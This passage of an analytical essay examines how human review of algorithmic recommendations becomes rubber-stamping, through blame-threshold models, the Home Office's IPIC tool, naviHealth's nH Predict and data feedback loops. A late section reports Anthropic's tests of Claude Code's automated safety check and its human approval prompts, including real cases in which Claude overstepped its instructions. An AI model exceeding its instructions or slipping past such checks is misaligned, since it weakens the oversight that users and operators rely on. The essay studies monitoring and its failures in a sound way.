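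Explanations require fewer resources, but they can make the problem worse. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether or not it was correct. In later work on language models, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, notably when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided. In the formula, a useful explanation reduces the effort of checking, while a merely persuasive one lowers the reviewer's estimate of q without giving her better reason to trust the tool.

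A compromise is to withhold the recommendation in only some cases. van de Sande and colleagues propose something similar for hospitals, with scheduled periods of work or simulation with the software off and separate audits of how doctors perform with and without it. If reviewers decided one case in ten unaided, 1,000 cases would take 500 extra minutes on the same figures. Reviewers would catch few errors directly, but they would keep some practice in judging a whole case, and the office would learn where the tool and its staff disagree. The cases would have to be chosen at random, because staff would probably pick the easy ones.

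## Why rejecting a recommendation costs more than accepting it

A reviewer may read the whole file, conclude that the recommendation is probably wrong, and accept it anyway, perhaps because she expects more trouble from rejecting it than from accepting it.

### How sure a reviewer has to be

Let r be the reviewer's confidence that the recommendation is wrong, on a scale from 0 to 1. She expects blame b1 if she accepts a wrong recommendation and blame b2 if she rejects a right one. Rejecting also takes effort e, such as writing a justification. She has a personal reason to reject when

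r × b1 > (1 − r) × b2 + e

or, rearranged, when r is greater than (b2 + e) ÷ (b1 + b2).

If wrong rejections and wrong acceptances bring equal blame and justifying a rejection takes no effort, the threshold is 50 per cent, so she rejects whatever she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong rejection brings three times as much blame as a wrong acceptance, and justifying a rejection is half as unpleasant as being blamed for a wrong acceptance (b1 = 1, b2 = 3, e = 0.5), the threshold rises to 87.5 per cent. Either change alone would raise it to 75 per cent.

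If she rejects a recommendation only when she is at least 87.5 per cent sure it is wrong, she would accept ten in a row that she thought were each 80 per cent likely to be wrong. If her confidence is well founded, about eight of them would be wrong, but the log would show ten agreements, the same as if she had never opened the files.

Effort matters most when the reviewer is unlikely to be blamed for either choice. An effort of 0.05 raises the threshold to only 52.5 per cent if b1 and b2 are both 1, but to 75 per cent if both are 0.1. Once e is larger than b1, the threshold passes 100 per cent, so even a reviewer who is certain the recommendation is wrong does better for herself by accepting it.

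Reviewers probably face more blame for rejecting a right recommendation (b2) than for accepting a wrong one (b1). A reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation can point to the tool and to the managers who bought it, while one who rejects a right recommendation acted alone, against advice that turned out to be good. Polish counsellors, for example, feared that their supervisors would question them about profiles they had changed. Managers can widen the gap by setting targets for how often reviewers agree with the tool, as the American care-management company naviHealth did. But in some cases, accepting a wrong recommendation can bring more blame. A Spanish police officer who leaves a low risk score unchanged before a killing may face harder questions than one who raised a score needlessly.

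None of these terms measures the harm to the person the case concerns. Suppose the tool recommends detention, and wrongly detaining someone does three times as much harm as wrongly leaving them at liberty. An organisation that cared only about harm would want its staff to reject the recommendation once they were 25 per cent confident that it was wrong. A reviewer with a threshold of 87.5 per cent would accept it whenever their confidence that it was wrong fell between those two figures.

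### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which people its immigration enforcement staff should deal with next and what action to consider. The tool includes or excludes cases using fixed "business rules" and does not learn from data. Much of the public information about it comes from redacted manuals that campaigners obtained through freedom of information requests. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) describes the manuals in detail.

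One set of rules helps staff prepare to remove people from the country. The caseworker sees tabs on matters such as the person's documents, family status, vulnerability and barriers to removal, and should also check the ministry's main case databases. She can then accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold.

| Removal recommendations | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | None | Choice from a drop-down list, with optional free text |
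| Other systems | Staff enter the action before it can happen | Staff update records so that the tool does not recommend the person again |
| Time to change the choice | 5 days | 20 days |

Caseworkers must also give a reason for putting a case on hold, so accepting is the only one of the three choices they need not explain. But the explanation for a rejection can be as short as a menu choice, which probably takes seconds. Updating the other records may take longer. The Home Office has pointed out that accepting a recommendation has no effect by itself, because staff still have to enter the action in the core systems. If the same caseworker does that, rejecting may be no more work overall than accepting.

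The stated purpose of collecting reasons for rejection is to find faults in the rules and the data. This is sensible, because the tool would be harder to correct if its developers never learned why staff disagreed with it. The ministry could pursue this aim without making rejection more work than acceptance, for instance by also asking for reasons in a sample of accepted cases.

The time limits are harder to interpret. Staff have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, which Privacy International counts as another push towards acceptance. The longer period does leave more time for second thoughts or a supervisor's questions, but accepted cases may have the shorter period only because someone has to act on them. In the version of the tool that moves people to digital reporting, the manual allows staff to change an acceptance only if they have made a mistake, and sets no such condition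 for changing a rejection.

In a complaint filed on 18 August 2025 with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, Privacy International argued that these "design nudges", together with unclear guidance, encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data through IPIC and a second tool, used in reviews of GPS tagging, according to *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*.

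In an earlier freedom of information case, settled by the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office told the ICO that it encouraged staff to reject recommendations they thought inappropriate and set no targets for how many they accepted or rejected. The ICO accepted the Home Office's explanation that IPIC only makes recommendations. However, the case was about which documents the Home Office had to release, and did not decide whether its human review satisfied data protection law.

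Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* had warned in October 2024 that "punishing targets and casework backlogs" would tempt officials to rubber-stamp recommendations. This is compatible with the ministry's statement, because an office can have no target for acceptances and still press its staff to clear cases. Every extra minute spent on a rejection then counts against them.

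Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the complaint. By early December 2026, the ICO appeared to have published no ruling on it. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), an October 2026 report for the Open Rights Group, listed IPIC as still in use or on trial in the immigration system.

The ICO reprimanded the Home Office in November 2026 over Helios, a separate system that holds border watch lists. The case shows how much effort objecting can take. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), officers could not correct a wrong record themselves and had no dedicated way to report one. The Home Office also told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record at fault.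 Over ten days in October 2024, staff sent 87 correction requests to the team that had corrected errors in the previous system but could not change records in Helios. Other officers may have reported nothing because they did not know how.

There is no comparable evidence for IPIC. The manuals establish that caseworkers must take an extra step to reject a recommendation, but not that anyone has accepted one against her own judgement. The Home Office could test this by no longer requiring a random half of its caseworkers to give a reason for rejecting. If they then rejected noticeably more recommendations than the other half, the extra step would have been holding them back. Reviewing the additional rejections would show whether they were justified.

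### Formal and real authority

A caseworker's powers on paper can differ from her powers in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. In its model, a superior has the right to choose a project and a subordinate can propose one. The superior has to spend effort to find out what the projects are worth. If she finds out, she picks the one she prefers. If she doesn't, she approves the subordinate's proposal, provided their interests are close enough, because choosing blindly could be disastrous.

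The subordinate's proposal therefore settles the matter with probability (1 − E) × i, where E is the chance that the superior is informed and i is the chance that the subordinate is. If a recommendation tool takes the subordinate's place, i is close to 1, because the tool nearly always has a proposal. If a reviewer learns enough to judge 60 per cent of her cases for herself, the tool's recommendation settles the other 40 per cent. If her caseload doubles and she can judge only 30 per cent, it settles 70 per cent, although her formal authority has not changed.

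In the model, subordinates also investigate less when their superiors intervene more, because their findings are less likely to matter. Software has no motivation to lose, but its reviewer does, because she is also a subordinate. If her supervisors question or reverse most of her rejections, she gains little from studying the files. Heavy blame for rejecting also gives her a reason to stop looking, as the blame inequality implies. If she must be 87.5 per cent sure of an error to reject a recommendation, a check that leaves her 80 per cent sure will not change her decision.

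In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior gives up real authority because she lacks information. A reviewer who has examined the case and disagrees with the recommendation but still accepts it gives up real authority despite having the information. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing on human oversight, which Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, also published, lists wrong assumptions about oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide and that they have suitable means to override the system.

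### When departing from the recommendation is itself costly

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model an informed decision-maker of this kind. In their model, advice changes what people believe and also what they want, because a mistake hurts more if they made it against the recommendation. Economists usually assume that advice changes only beliefs.

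A judge deciding whether to detain or release a defendant can make two kinds of mistake. In this illustration, detaining someone who would have caused no trouble carries a loss of 1, and releasing someone who then offends or fails to appear carries a loss of 3. With no tool, the judge should release anyone whose risk of offending or failing to appear is at most 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25 per cent. With a tool, there is an added penalty of 4 for any mistake the judge makes by going against the tool's advice.

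| Tool's recommendation | Judge releases if the risk is at most |
|---|---|
| No tool | 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25% |
| Detain | 1 ÷ (1 + 3 + 4) = 12.5% |
| Release | (1 + 4) ÷ (1 + 3 + 4) = 62.5% |

The risk here is the judge's own estimate after considering the recommendation as evidence. If she puts it at 20 per cent and the tool recommends detention, she detains a defendant she would otherwise release. If she puts it at 40 per cent and the tool recommends release, she releases a defendant she would otherwise detain. What she learned in the courtroom affects the outcome less than it should, which is the inefficiency that concerns McLaughlin and Spiess.

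McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons for the penalty for rejecting a recommendation. The first is institutional, because a rejection may trigger an audit or a public backlash. The second comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people measure outcomes from a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If the recommendation becomes the reference point, the penalty could exist even when no supervisor is watching. They also cite Albright's work on bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks.

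Their penalty applies only to departures that turn out badly, so a judge who is certain she is right always follows her own view. By contrast, the reviewer must spend the effort e in the blame inequality on every rejection, including the correct ones, so paperwork deters rejections less selectively than blame does.

Based on the model, designers could change the tool in two ways. If people are reluctant to overrule a recommendation to detain, the tool should recommend detention less often. It could also return "don't know" when its prediction is least certain, so that the judge can use her own information without penalty. Her judgement would then decide the borderline cases, where the tool has least to offer. Withholding recommendations at random has a different purpose, which is to keep reviewers in practice.

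*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports a later online experiment in which people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with different recommendation algorithms. People performed best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that they follow advice only when unsure. They outperformed both people without help and the best algorithm alone. The experiment supports designing advice around how people respond to it, but it provides little evidence about blame because the participants had no supervisor and no career at stake.

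### When obstacles to rejection help

If most rejections are mistakes, making rejection harder should improve decisions. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that both laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in harmful ways. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports that adding a human made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 studies, only 16 of which found that people with algorithmic help did better than both people alone and algorithms alone.

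Whether an obstacle to rejecting recommendations helps depends on how well reviewers know when they are right. Suppose a reviewer is 70 per cent sure that the tool is wrong in each of 100 cases and 90 per cent sure in each of another 100, and that wrongly accepting a recommendation does as much harm as wrongly rejecting one. If her confidence is accurate, rejecting all 200 recommendations corrects 160 errors and creates 40, a net gain of 120. If the obstacle led her to reject only when she was at least 87.5 per cent sure, she would reject only the second group, and the net gain would fall to 80. But if she is overconfident, and is right in only 40 cases of the first group and 80 of the second, rejecting everything yields a net gain of 40, while rejecting only the second group yields 60.

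A field experiment in China found such a gain. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) worked with a retailer that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines and uses AI to decide how much of each product to restock. They randomly assigned 553 workers to one of three groups: those who could not override the AI, those who could override it freely, and those who could reduce its quantities for at most two products per machine.

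| Rule | Stock | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | down 1.95% | down 1.19% |
| At most two reductions per machine | down 1.28% | no loss |

The workers with a limit on overrides achieved about two thirds of the stock reduction without losing sales, because they chose better products to override. Experienced workers benefited most from the limit. So the workers had useful information that the AI lacked, and they used it better when they had to be selective.

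This is good evidence that more freedom to override is not always better, but it doesn't show that workers should have to explain their overrides. A limit of two overrides lets a worker make her strongest objections without extra work, and makes her save them for the products where they matter most. A compulsory explanation adds the same work to every objection, so a tired reviewer may drop a strong one because the form is tedious. The experiment also involved little blame, and the retailer could see from its sales figures whether an override had been a mistake. Immigration staff seldom get such clear feedback, and they can't ration their objections in the same way, because a caseworker who had used up her two rejections would have to accept the third wrong recommendation, however sure she was that it was wrong.

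## How accepted suggestions turn into targets, settings and written rules

A reviewer who usually accepts the AI's recommendation could drop the habit on her own. That gets harder once her employer trains recruits to accept recommendations too, judges staff by whether they do, and hires only enough people to work that way.

### Routines and newcomers

Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change*, distinguish people's description of a routine from their performance of it. The description, which they call the ostensive aspect, is the general idea of how an office handles a case, while the performance is what particular people do on a particular day. Staff use the description to guide their work and to account for it afterwards, but their daily work also changes the description. A written procedure may differ from both the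 description and the performance.

Staff in a job centre might describe their routine as interviewing the person, considering the computer's suggestion and then deciding. If they confirm the suggestion 99 times in 100, their routine is closer to filling in the form and confirming. Eventually a recruit asks how the job works, and a colleague describes what she actually does. Overrides work against this change in description, because each one gives staff a reason to keep saying that they make the decision.

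Berger and Luckmann's *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966) helps explain why new staff matter so much. Two people who have worked out a way to share a task remember inventing it, so they know they could do it differently. People who join later see it as how things are done. They don't remember the original reasons, so someone has to supply a justification, which may be one nobody had in mind at the start. A counsellor who once decided cases without software knows she can reject the software's result, but her successor may never have seen anyone do so.

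Neither theory can show that a particular recommendation has hardened into policy, but both give reason to look at what recruits learn. In *Make Way for the Algorithms*, Pachidi, Berends and colleagues (2021) followed the sales organisation of a telecommunications company. Its account managers relied on personal contact and long relationships to judge what customers might buy. Data scientists then introduced an algorithm that predicted sales opportunities from large datasets.

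The account managers disliked the change but pretended to comply while trying to carry on as before. The data scientists, meanwhile, presented the technology in its best light. Each side's behaviour reinforced the other's, and the company ended up adopting the change in full, basing sales decisions on model predictions instead of the account managers' knowledge of their customers.

The study covered one company, so it can't show how often this happens. But the account managers were still thinking for themselves, so a recommendation can harden into policy even when reviewers remain attentive. Polish counsellors who steered the questionnaire also left a record of agreement with the software. In the sales organisation, feigned agreement helped the algorithm's advocates win.

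### nH Predict: from guide to target

Medicare is the United States' public health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the coverage. These insurers pay for nursing home stays after a hospital visit, and many hire a company called naviHealth to manage that care. Most public knowledge of naviHealth's methods comes from a series by Ross and Herman (2023) for the health news site STAT, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

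NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with records of 6 million earlier patients, using details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. It estimates the patient's length of stay and produces a target discharge date. A case manager, often a nurse or therapist, runs the algorithm and follows the patient's progress. The case manager can press for more time or recommend that the insurer stop paying, and one of naviHealth's physicians makes the final decision. The company called the prediction "a guide" for telling families and care providers what help a patient might need.

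In June 2019, the nH Predict algorithm estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day although, according to her medical notes, she could not dress herself. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative".

UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020 through its Optum division. Former employees told Ross and Herman that before the purchase they used the algorithm to anticipate a patient's length of stay, and that afterward managers expected them to achieve the predicted length. Walter's case, which involved a different insurer, suggests that some decisions already followed the prediction closely before the purchase.

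The number of clinical staff grew after the purchase, and Optum standardised their training. One training document gave case managers a reply to use when a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave. They were to say that the projection came from a comparison with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" That question puts the burden of proof on the patient. NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay and was not absolute.

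In 2021, case managers in at least two states complained internally that physicians were ending payment for patients the case managers had marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor said that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

According to the internal documents, naviHealth set case managers a target for 2022 of keeping stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days, and tightened it to less than 1 per cent for 2023. The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together, so if the algorithm allotted ten patients 100 days between them, they could stay no more than 101 days in total.

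One case manager had 27 patients. If each had a predicted stay of 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and the extra time allowed for all of them combined would fall from about 14 days under the 2022 target to fewer than 5 under the 2023 one. In a case that an association of nursing homes described to the Senate, the algorithm predicted a stay of 13.2 days for a patient who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. One such patient would exceed either allowance. The 2023 target counted short stays, so early departures could make room for longer ones, but extending one patient's stay still left less extra time for the others, whatever their medical needs.

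Former employees said they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals that included length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload.

UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says medical directors decide whether to end payment, using Medicare's criteria, and that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or give employees an incentive to do so. A spokesperson acknowledged the 1 per cent target but said it was one of several measures, was based on company-wide data and did not apply to any individual patient's care.

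Even if the company's description of who decides was accurate, the target could still matter, because it applied to the case managers, who prepared the case before a physician saw it. A physician with full authority to approve a longer stay can't weigh an argument for one that the case manager was afraid to make.

The target also makes comparing predicted and actual stays an unreliable test of the model. If staff work to end stays on the predicted day, the two will match even if the predictions are poor. And if naviHealth adds the shortened stays to its database, later predictions will be partly based on them, as if they showed how much care people need.

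### The Senate's findings and the Lokken lawsuit

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found from UnitedHealthcare's data that the insurer refused 10.9 per cent of requests for care in nursing homes and similar facilities in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, the kind of nursing home where nH Predict is used, the rate rose from 1.4 per cent in 2019 to 12.6 per cent in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests.

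Those figures concern admissions to facilities, whereas the reported target concerned length of stay. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions, but one current and one former employee told Ross and Herman that naviHealth had used it to screen admission requests until mid-2023. The Senate report shows that refusals rose, but not how much of the rise came from predictive tools.

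In November 2023, Gene Lokken's family and others sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict "in place of real medical professionals".

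In February 2025 a judge ruled that federal law displaced several of the claims, but he let two contract claims proceed. Those two depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to disclose much of what an outsider would need to answer that question:

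- policies and staff training for nursing-facility claims since January 2017, which allow a comparison of practice before and after the tool
- documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions
- evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and of medical directors who make care recommendations, since November 2017
- any savings the company projected from buying naviHealth
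- the internal AI Review Board's records on the tool

UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the model's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines. The order expressly defers the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. These dates may have changed, because on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) postponed a deadline for expert evidence and told the two sides to propose extensions to other deadlines.

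### Why reversed appeals are not an error rate

In the complaint, the plaintiffs put nH Predict's error rate at 90 per cent, a figure that has spread widely. Potter explains that it comes from the share of challenged denials that were later reversed. The plaintiffs state that share "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but have not yet proved it.

Even an exact reversal rate would not measure the model's errors, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. For example, PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95% appealed SNF admission denials* (2026) gives figures from the US health department's inspector general on admissions to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Together, 19 insurers refused 12 per cent of requests. Patients or their care providers appealed only 18 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of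 those.

Out of 1,000 refusals, then, people appealed 180 and insurers reversed 171. Nobody tested the other 820, so the reversal rate is compatible with anywhere from 17 per cent of refusals being wrong, if all 820 were sound, to 99 per cent, if none were.

According to the complaint, only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, which would leave even more refusals untested. But the complaint's footnote cites a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage.

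A refusal also differs from a prediction. NH Predict estimates a number of days, so measuring its error means comparing the estimate with the time patients needed, including patients who had no dispute. An estimate that is too long gives nobody a reason to appeal. And an insurer may reverse a refusal because new documents have arrived or the patient has got worse, even if the original estimate was reasonable.

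The reversals are still a reason to doubt the first decisions. ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs* reports that insurers reversed only 36 per cent of appealed refusals for long-term acute care hospitals and 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation. But UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 per cent for skilled nursing, according to a July letter from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). An insurer that reverses nearly every refusal people appeal probably issues many that it could not defend, whether a model or a person was at fault.

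### How the alternative disappears

An organisation may be free to stop following a tool but no longer able to work without it. Staff turnover is the slowest cause. If a quarter of an office's staff leave each year and are replaced by recruits, 42 per cent of the original staff remain after three years and 24 per cent after five. Their replacements learned the job from training material like naviHealth's, in which the predicted date is the starting point.

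Staffing levels can have the same effect sooner. UnitedHealthcare tested another tool, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which points reviewers to evidence in a patient's file. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the tool shortened each review by six to ten minutes. If such a tool cut reviews from 30 minutes to 22 in an office with 1,000 cases a week, the weekly work would fall from 500 hours to 367. If managers then cut staff to match, the office couldn't return to 30-minute reviews for every case without hiring, because the remaining staff would have time for only 733 a week.

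The naviHealth case manager with 27 patients sometimes had 40, and told Ross and Herman that it was impossible to process everything correctly. With that many patients, case managers may not have time to make their own estimate and may have only the algorithm's date to use.

An organisation that contracts out a task can lose the skill to do it. NaviHealth offered to manage all of a patient's care for the first 60 to 90 days after hospital and share the savings with the insurer. An insurer that accepts may stop employing people who could make its own estimate. If it later wanted a different method, it would have to rebuild a department or find another contractor. By June 2024, naviHealth was handling half of all requests for skilled nursing admission in the inspector general's data, according to the American Hospital Association.

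Managers find it hard to give up a practice once its savings are in the budget, even when they would like to. The Senate report describes a 2022 presentation at CVS, another large insurer, about a plan to require advance approval for fewer treatments. CVS had put the plan aside because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

### Claude Code's change of default

Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, in which the AI model Claude writes and runs software, used to ask users for approval before it ran most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

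Most commands are harmless, so approving 97 per cent of them could reflect good judgement. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they were capable of objecting. But many individual users had stopped looking at commands altogether and had turned their habit of approving them into settings. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped the prompts, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some commands automatically.

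Anthropic then measured the catch rate directly. It paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though the swap could do no damage. An automated checker, called auto mode, judged the same commands.

| Dangerous commands | Number | Share of 1,053 |
|---|---|---|
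| Stopped by human review | 143 | 13.6% |
| Stopped by the automated check | 937 | 89.0% |
| Stopped by the human only | 6 | 0.6% |
| Missed by both | 110 | 10.4% |

Keeping the human as a second check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, a decline consistent with the experiments on attention.

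The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also ran the test on its own product, and it benefits commercially if users let Claude work longer without interruption. As supporting evidence, Anthropic reported that among real sessions flagged by its safety systems, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

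The test compares the automated check with what people usually do, not with the best they could do. In the earlier article, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17 per cent of a small set of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. It also called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The August announcement still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

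On 14 August 2026 auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans. In October the company said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. Users can return to manual prompts with a keyboard shortcut, and administrators can fix the setting for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off. A user who switches back regains the authority to approve each action, but she may not review them carefully, because she faces the same stream of prompts that wore out the testers' attention.

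At naviHealth the prediction officially remained a guide, but former employees said managers enforced it. Anthropic acknowledged that approval had become a reflex for many users and stopped relying on it by default. The two cases also differ in who bears the risk. A programmer who loses files to a bad command can usually change the setting herself, while a nursing-home patient could not change a case manager's target and probably did not know about it.

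### Signs of open adoption

An organisation that openly turns a recommendation into a rule can say who made the decision and why, when it will review the rule, and how to undo it. In 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee tentatively approved a model that sorted requests into those the software could approve and those that needed a person. The committee's records are a useful comparison with the other two cases.

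| Sign | UnitedHealthcare's approval model | NaviHealth's 1% target | Claude Code's auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named decision-maker | A committee, by recorded vote | None named in STAT's account of the target | Anthropic |
| Stated reason | Faster reviews; evidence that earlier reviews had missed | "Appropriate utilization" | Published test results; fewer interruptions |
| Review date | A promise to revisit the rules, with no date in the Senate's account | Annual goals, but no known review of the tool | None announced |
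| Way back | Send more requests to people | Ask for more time and risk missing the target | A key combination or an administrator's setting |

The committee's decision has most of the signs, but patients could not see any of them. The minutes became public because the Senate obtained them. A bank's credit-score cutoff may be just as hidden from applicants. Public bodies may face legal limits on applying rules they never formally adopted.

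A stated reason is most useful when evidence could prove it wrong. Anyone who doubts Anthropic's reason can repeat the test with other commands and other people. A reason like "appropriate utilization" could justify a target of 1, 3 or 10 per cent equally well. A review date matters because the comparison gets harder as experienced staff leave and fewer people work without the tool. Anthropic would have a stronger case if it had committed to repeating its test by a given date, with users reviewing their own projects.

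A practice may continue after the rule behind it is withdrawn. NaviHealth also had written rules, separate from the algorithm, that barred front-line clinicians from approving skilled nursing care for most people who lived permanently in nursing homes. Clinicians had to send these requests to physicians, who almost always refused them, according to one current and one former employee. NaviHealth disputed that and said the cases were complex. On 8 November 2023, managers told clinicians to stop following the restrictions and use more of their own discretion. The company attributed the change to an internal review.

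In June 2024, seven months after the rule ended, naviHealth was still refusing nursing-home residents more than three times as often as other Medicare Advantage members, according to inspector general data cited in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations letter. Its refusal rate for residents was nearly 50 per cent higher than other insurers'. Some of the gap between residents and other members may be legitimate, because residents already receive care where they live. Without figures from before November 2023, nobody outside the company can tell whether refusals fell when the rule ended or staff kept applying it from habit.

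## How the record of decisions hides the recommendation's influence

NaviHealth could presumably still work out its refusal rates from before November 2023. Other evidence about a recommendation is never created, or changes as people use the tool. Even an auditor with access to every file might therefore find no sign that the recommendation had decided anything.

### Outcomes of the option not chosen

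A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call this the *selective-labels problem*, where a label is the outcome a model learns to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. A defendant in jail can't skip a court date, so nobody can check whether the risk tool's prediction was right. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes a similar gap in child welfare, where offices see some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the cases they investigate.

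Suppose a tool recommends refusing 300 of 1,000 loan applicants and the loan officers follow it every time. Of the 700 people who get loans, 665 repay. The bank's records don't show how many would have repaid if it had lent to everyone. The number could be anywhere from 665, if all 300 refusals were right, to 965, if all were wrong.

Overrides narrow this range. If officers override 10 per cent of the 300 refusals, the bank sees how 30 of them turn out, but at 1 per cent it sees only three. So as a recommendation hardens, the bank loses the evidence that could show the recommendation was wrong.

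Even the 30 are a poor guide to the other 270, because the officers picked them for a reason, perhaps a letter from a new employer that the tool didn't take into account. When decision-makers know things that aren't in the data, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers. It gets an exact answer only by assuming that the recorded data account for who was selected and that every kind of case had some chance of either decision.

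Hardening undermines the second assumption. If officers refuse every applicant of a certain kind, the bank has no similar borrowers to learn from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard statistical corrections often fail even if the data contain everything the experts knew. It proposes filling part of the gap with cases on which experts consistently agree. That is reasonable when the experts judge independently, but officers who all follow the same tool will agree even when it is wrong.

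Missing outcomes also affect who gets the blame, because a wrong approval shows up as a default but nobody can show that a particular refusal was wrong. An officer who accepts a wrong recommendation to refuse therefore faces almost no blame (b1 in the blame inequality is close to zero), so even a little extra effort can deter the officer from overriding it. The bank could recover some of the evidence by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse, though this would cause some extra defaults.

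### When decisions become training data

If outcomes are missing or expensive to establish, a developer may train the next model on what reviewers decided. Their decisions already contain the last model's recommendations, and a simple calculation shows what this can do to an error. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real system. In each round,

decision = a × model + (1 − a) × independent judgement

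and the next model copies the decisions exactly. Here a is the weight that the recommendation carries, from 0 to 1. It is not the acceptance rate, because a reviewer who examines a case and agrees with the tool is still using her independent judgement.

Suppose experienced loan officers, deciding alone, would approve 60 per cent of self-employed applicants, and that this is the correct rate. The first model recommends approving only 40 per cent, an error of 20 percentage points. If officers give the recommendation a weight of a = 0.5 and their own judgment the rest, they approve 50 per cent, and the next model, trained to match their decisions, has an error of 10 points. With a = 0.95, they approve 41 per cent and the next model's error is still 19 points. After n rounds, the error is 20 × aⁿ percentage points.

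| Weight on the recommendation (a) | Rounds until the error halves |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 69 |

A bank that retrained its model once a year would need more than 13 years to halve the error at a = 0.95.

The error eventually fades in this version, because the officers' own judgement stays at 60 per cent and keeps pulling the model back towards that figure. But their judgement may drift towards the model as they lose practice, or as recruits learn the job from past decisions. Suppose it moves 5 per cent of the way towards the model each round.

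| With a = 0.95 | Judgement stays put | Judgement drifts |
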